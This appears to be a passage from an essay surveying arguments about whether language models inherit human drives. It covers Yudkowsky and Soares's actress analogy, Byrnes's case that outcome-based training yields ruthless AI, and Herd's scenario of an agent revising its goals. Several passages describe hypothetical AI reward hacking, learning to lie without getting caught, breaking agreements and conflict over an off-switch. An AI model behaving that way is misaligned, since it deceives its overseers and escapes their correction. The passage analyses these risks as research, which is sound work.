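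Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe is less reassuring about conflict than about extinction, since AIs no more warlike than a typical nation could still start a war.

### Predicting people and resembling them

Both the hope that models will share human decency and the fear that they will share human drives assume that learning to predict people makes a network like them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She might become very good at acting drunk, but she wouldn't become drunk. If she did, her thinking would get sloppy and she might confuse one drunk with another, so training that rewarded accurate predictions would push her back towards sobriety.

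People sometimes predict others by becoming a little like them. To guess how an angry friend will behave, we may let ourselves feel some of the anger. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains share a basic structure, so each of us can use our own as a model of someone else's. A network starts with nothing in common with the people it predicts and has to learn how they behave from scratch. The two writers conclude that kind words from a chatbot are a mask over something unknown and not very human. They expect that a model trained only on humanity's kindest writing might move them to tears, but "it wouldn't be real".

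If a network can predict angry people without becoming angry, it can also predict conquerors without wanting to conquer anything. This would weaken the case that models inherit human drives as much as the case that they inherit human decency. Anyone who uses the actress example to dismiss a model's good manners can't also treat its villainous moments as evidence of its true nature. We would still be uncertain about what the network wants, if it wants anything.

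The example also relies on drunkenness, which would make it harder for the actress to predict people. A sense of fairness might not do so, and sharing it might help her predict fair-minded people. The actress also had wishes of her own before she entered the bar, but a network starts with random parameters, so it need not contain an agent with its own wishes, separate from the characters it imitates.

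Post-training also complicates the analogy, because it has the network play one part, the assistant, in almost every conversation. An actress who played the same generous woman every waking hour for years might well change. The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that something like this can happen, since the trained model's preferences affected its predictions of the user's words as well as the assistant's. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that deliberate training might make the inner actress resemble her role, but say this needs its own argument. That seems fair, and there is little evidence so far.

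If an AI system only imitates human behavior but never stops doing so, the people bargaining with it are about as well off as if the behavior were genuine. The danger is that it will stop when the stakes are high enough, and nobody can test in advance how it would act in a negotiation over control of the world's computing power.

### Learning from consequences

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that imitating people makes current models fairly safe but doesn't expect this to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how an AI could do something as impressive as inventing a new branch of science, since random actions would almost never succeed. He thinks that in practice the AI must either do what a skilled human would do or search for actions that achieve its goals for the future, which he calls consequentialism.

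Byrnes argues that consequentialism produces ruthlessness by default. A system that searches hard for ways to make people happy will consider drugging them, and one that loses points for lying will learn not to get caught. He cites the experience of researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant, whose programs regularly exploited gaps between the reward and what the programmer intended. Evolution gave people social instincts that restrain this tendency, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent into an AI.

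He thinks language models avoid this problem because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier essay, he estimates that 99% of the explanation for a language model's skilful output is that a human would have written something similar. He thinks imitation also limits them, because it can't produce superintelligence, which would have to go far beyond anything people have written. He therefore expects developers either to find a way to make language models learn from consequences or to replace them with something that does. He expects language models to be replaced, but predicts that the resulting AI will be ruthless in both cases.

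To explain why, he imagines sealing a huge number of AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and finding afterwards that they had invented whole new sciences. People have done something similar since 30,000 BC without outside help. The systems would have to test new ideas by their results, because errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right. As more of their knowledge came from this process, the influence of human text would fade. If each round of learning replaced a tenth of what remained from people, about 12% would be left after 20 rounds.

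A commenter under the post replied that people also learn from consequences, mostly without becoming ruthless. The commenter argued that a good enough imitation of people would invent new things as people do, with the same restraint. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the process by which the person changes. On his view, a model trained on a thousand students' diaries learns the subject and the usual mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has yet invented.

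That answer depends on a claim about language models' limits that many researchers would dispute. The commenter also objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which casts doubt on the claim that nearly all their abilities come from imitation. But this objection doesn't make the outlook safer. If rewards for results can take language models far beyond human knowledge, then Byrnes was wrong about which systems would become superintelligent but may still be right about the danger.

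The weaker part of his argument is the step from learning by results to ruthlessness. Human influence in the sealed box needn't fade steadily, because a system's existing values affect what it learns next. A scientist who cares about patients chooses different experiments from one who doesn't, and notices when a successful result harms patients. A model that began with human-like values might protect those values in the same way if it could choose its own tests of success. But developers usually choose the tests, and today's tests mostly check whether the answer is right or the task is done.

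A ruthless agent will settle whenever settling serves its goals, so it won't always fight. But its opponents would have a harder time trusting it, because it would break the agreement as soon as that served its goals better. Ruthlessness would therefore add to the problem that changes in power already create. It would also make opposed goals more likely, because the agent would be willing to use up anything people need that its objective omits.

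### Agents that reconsider their goals

Even an agent that starts with good goals might change them by reasoning about them. Seth Herd's 2025 post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* explores this through an imaginary future model called SuperClaude, which is helpful and ethical and has no hidden goal. SuperClaude is also good at long projects, which require it to keep asking what each step is for. It can tell that it is fixing a particular bug because the user wants a working program, but it has no clear answer from its training about why it does what the user wants.

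Herd worries that this reasoning can lead the model to consider situations that its training never covered. People reason this way on a small scale when they wonder whether giving money to one stranger commits them to giving it to the next hundred. A more capable AI might consider how its values would apply if it ran the world, and a rule that worked well for answering emails could give very strange results in that case. An AI with long-term memory could also keep its conclusion and act on it later.

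Human text probably makes such reflection more likely, because it describes many people who examine their lives and change course. But it also contains the reasons that lead most of them to keep their promises and care about others. Herd claims only that the results of reflection are very hard to predict, not that they will usually be bad. For example, SuperClaude might reflect and decide that it likes being helpful.

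One objection is that an agent can question a goal without being able to drop it. A person who wonders why she gets thirsty still gets thirsty, and training may make a model's tendency to follow instructions just as hard to reason away. The comparison has limits, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on a goal they reached by reasoning. Herd found no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason at length about their own goals, so there is little evidence either way so far.

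Reflection can also make an agreement less valuable, even if the agent's new goals are no worse, because the agent might later conclude that it never really wanted what it bargained for.

### How the answer depends on later training

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing language models with different alternatives. Salib and Goldstein compare them with a machine that pursues an arbitrary goal without limit, and a model full of human habits and conventions looks much easier to coexist with than that. Bengio and colleagues compare them with a predictor that has no goals. By that standard, any drive inherited from human text is an added danger. Both comparisons can be correct, and the first is more relevant if developers are going to build agents anyway.

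How much of a model's human character survives depends on how far later training rewards results. What the rewards favour matters at least as much as how many there are. Computing time is a poor measure of the effect on character, because a few thousand examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment. A long course of training on mathematics problems might therefore change a model's character less than a short one that rewarded it for winning negotiations by any means.

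If the human character survives, the likelihood of conflict depends on whether human-like goals are safe. They have been tolerable in people partly because nobody is strong enough to overpower everyone else, and because even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. An AI with ordinary human ambition, the ability to run as thousands of copies and no need for human help would lack both restraints. I think human-like goals are an advantage while AI systems remain about as powerful as the people and institutions around them. The advantage shrinks as the systems become more powerful, because a settlement then depends less on shared conventions and more on whether the stronger side cares what happens to the weaker one.

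Researchers could test part of this by saving versions of one model at different stages of reinforcement learning and having each play a bargaining game in which both sides lose something by fighting, the odds are uncertain and one side grows stronger over time. If later versions broke more agreements or rejected more deals that would have left both sides better off, that would be evidence that training on results was weakening the habits that help people settle. But a game with no real stakes might reveal little about how the same model would behave in an actual dispute over its off-switch.
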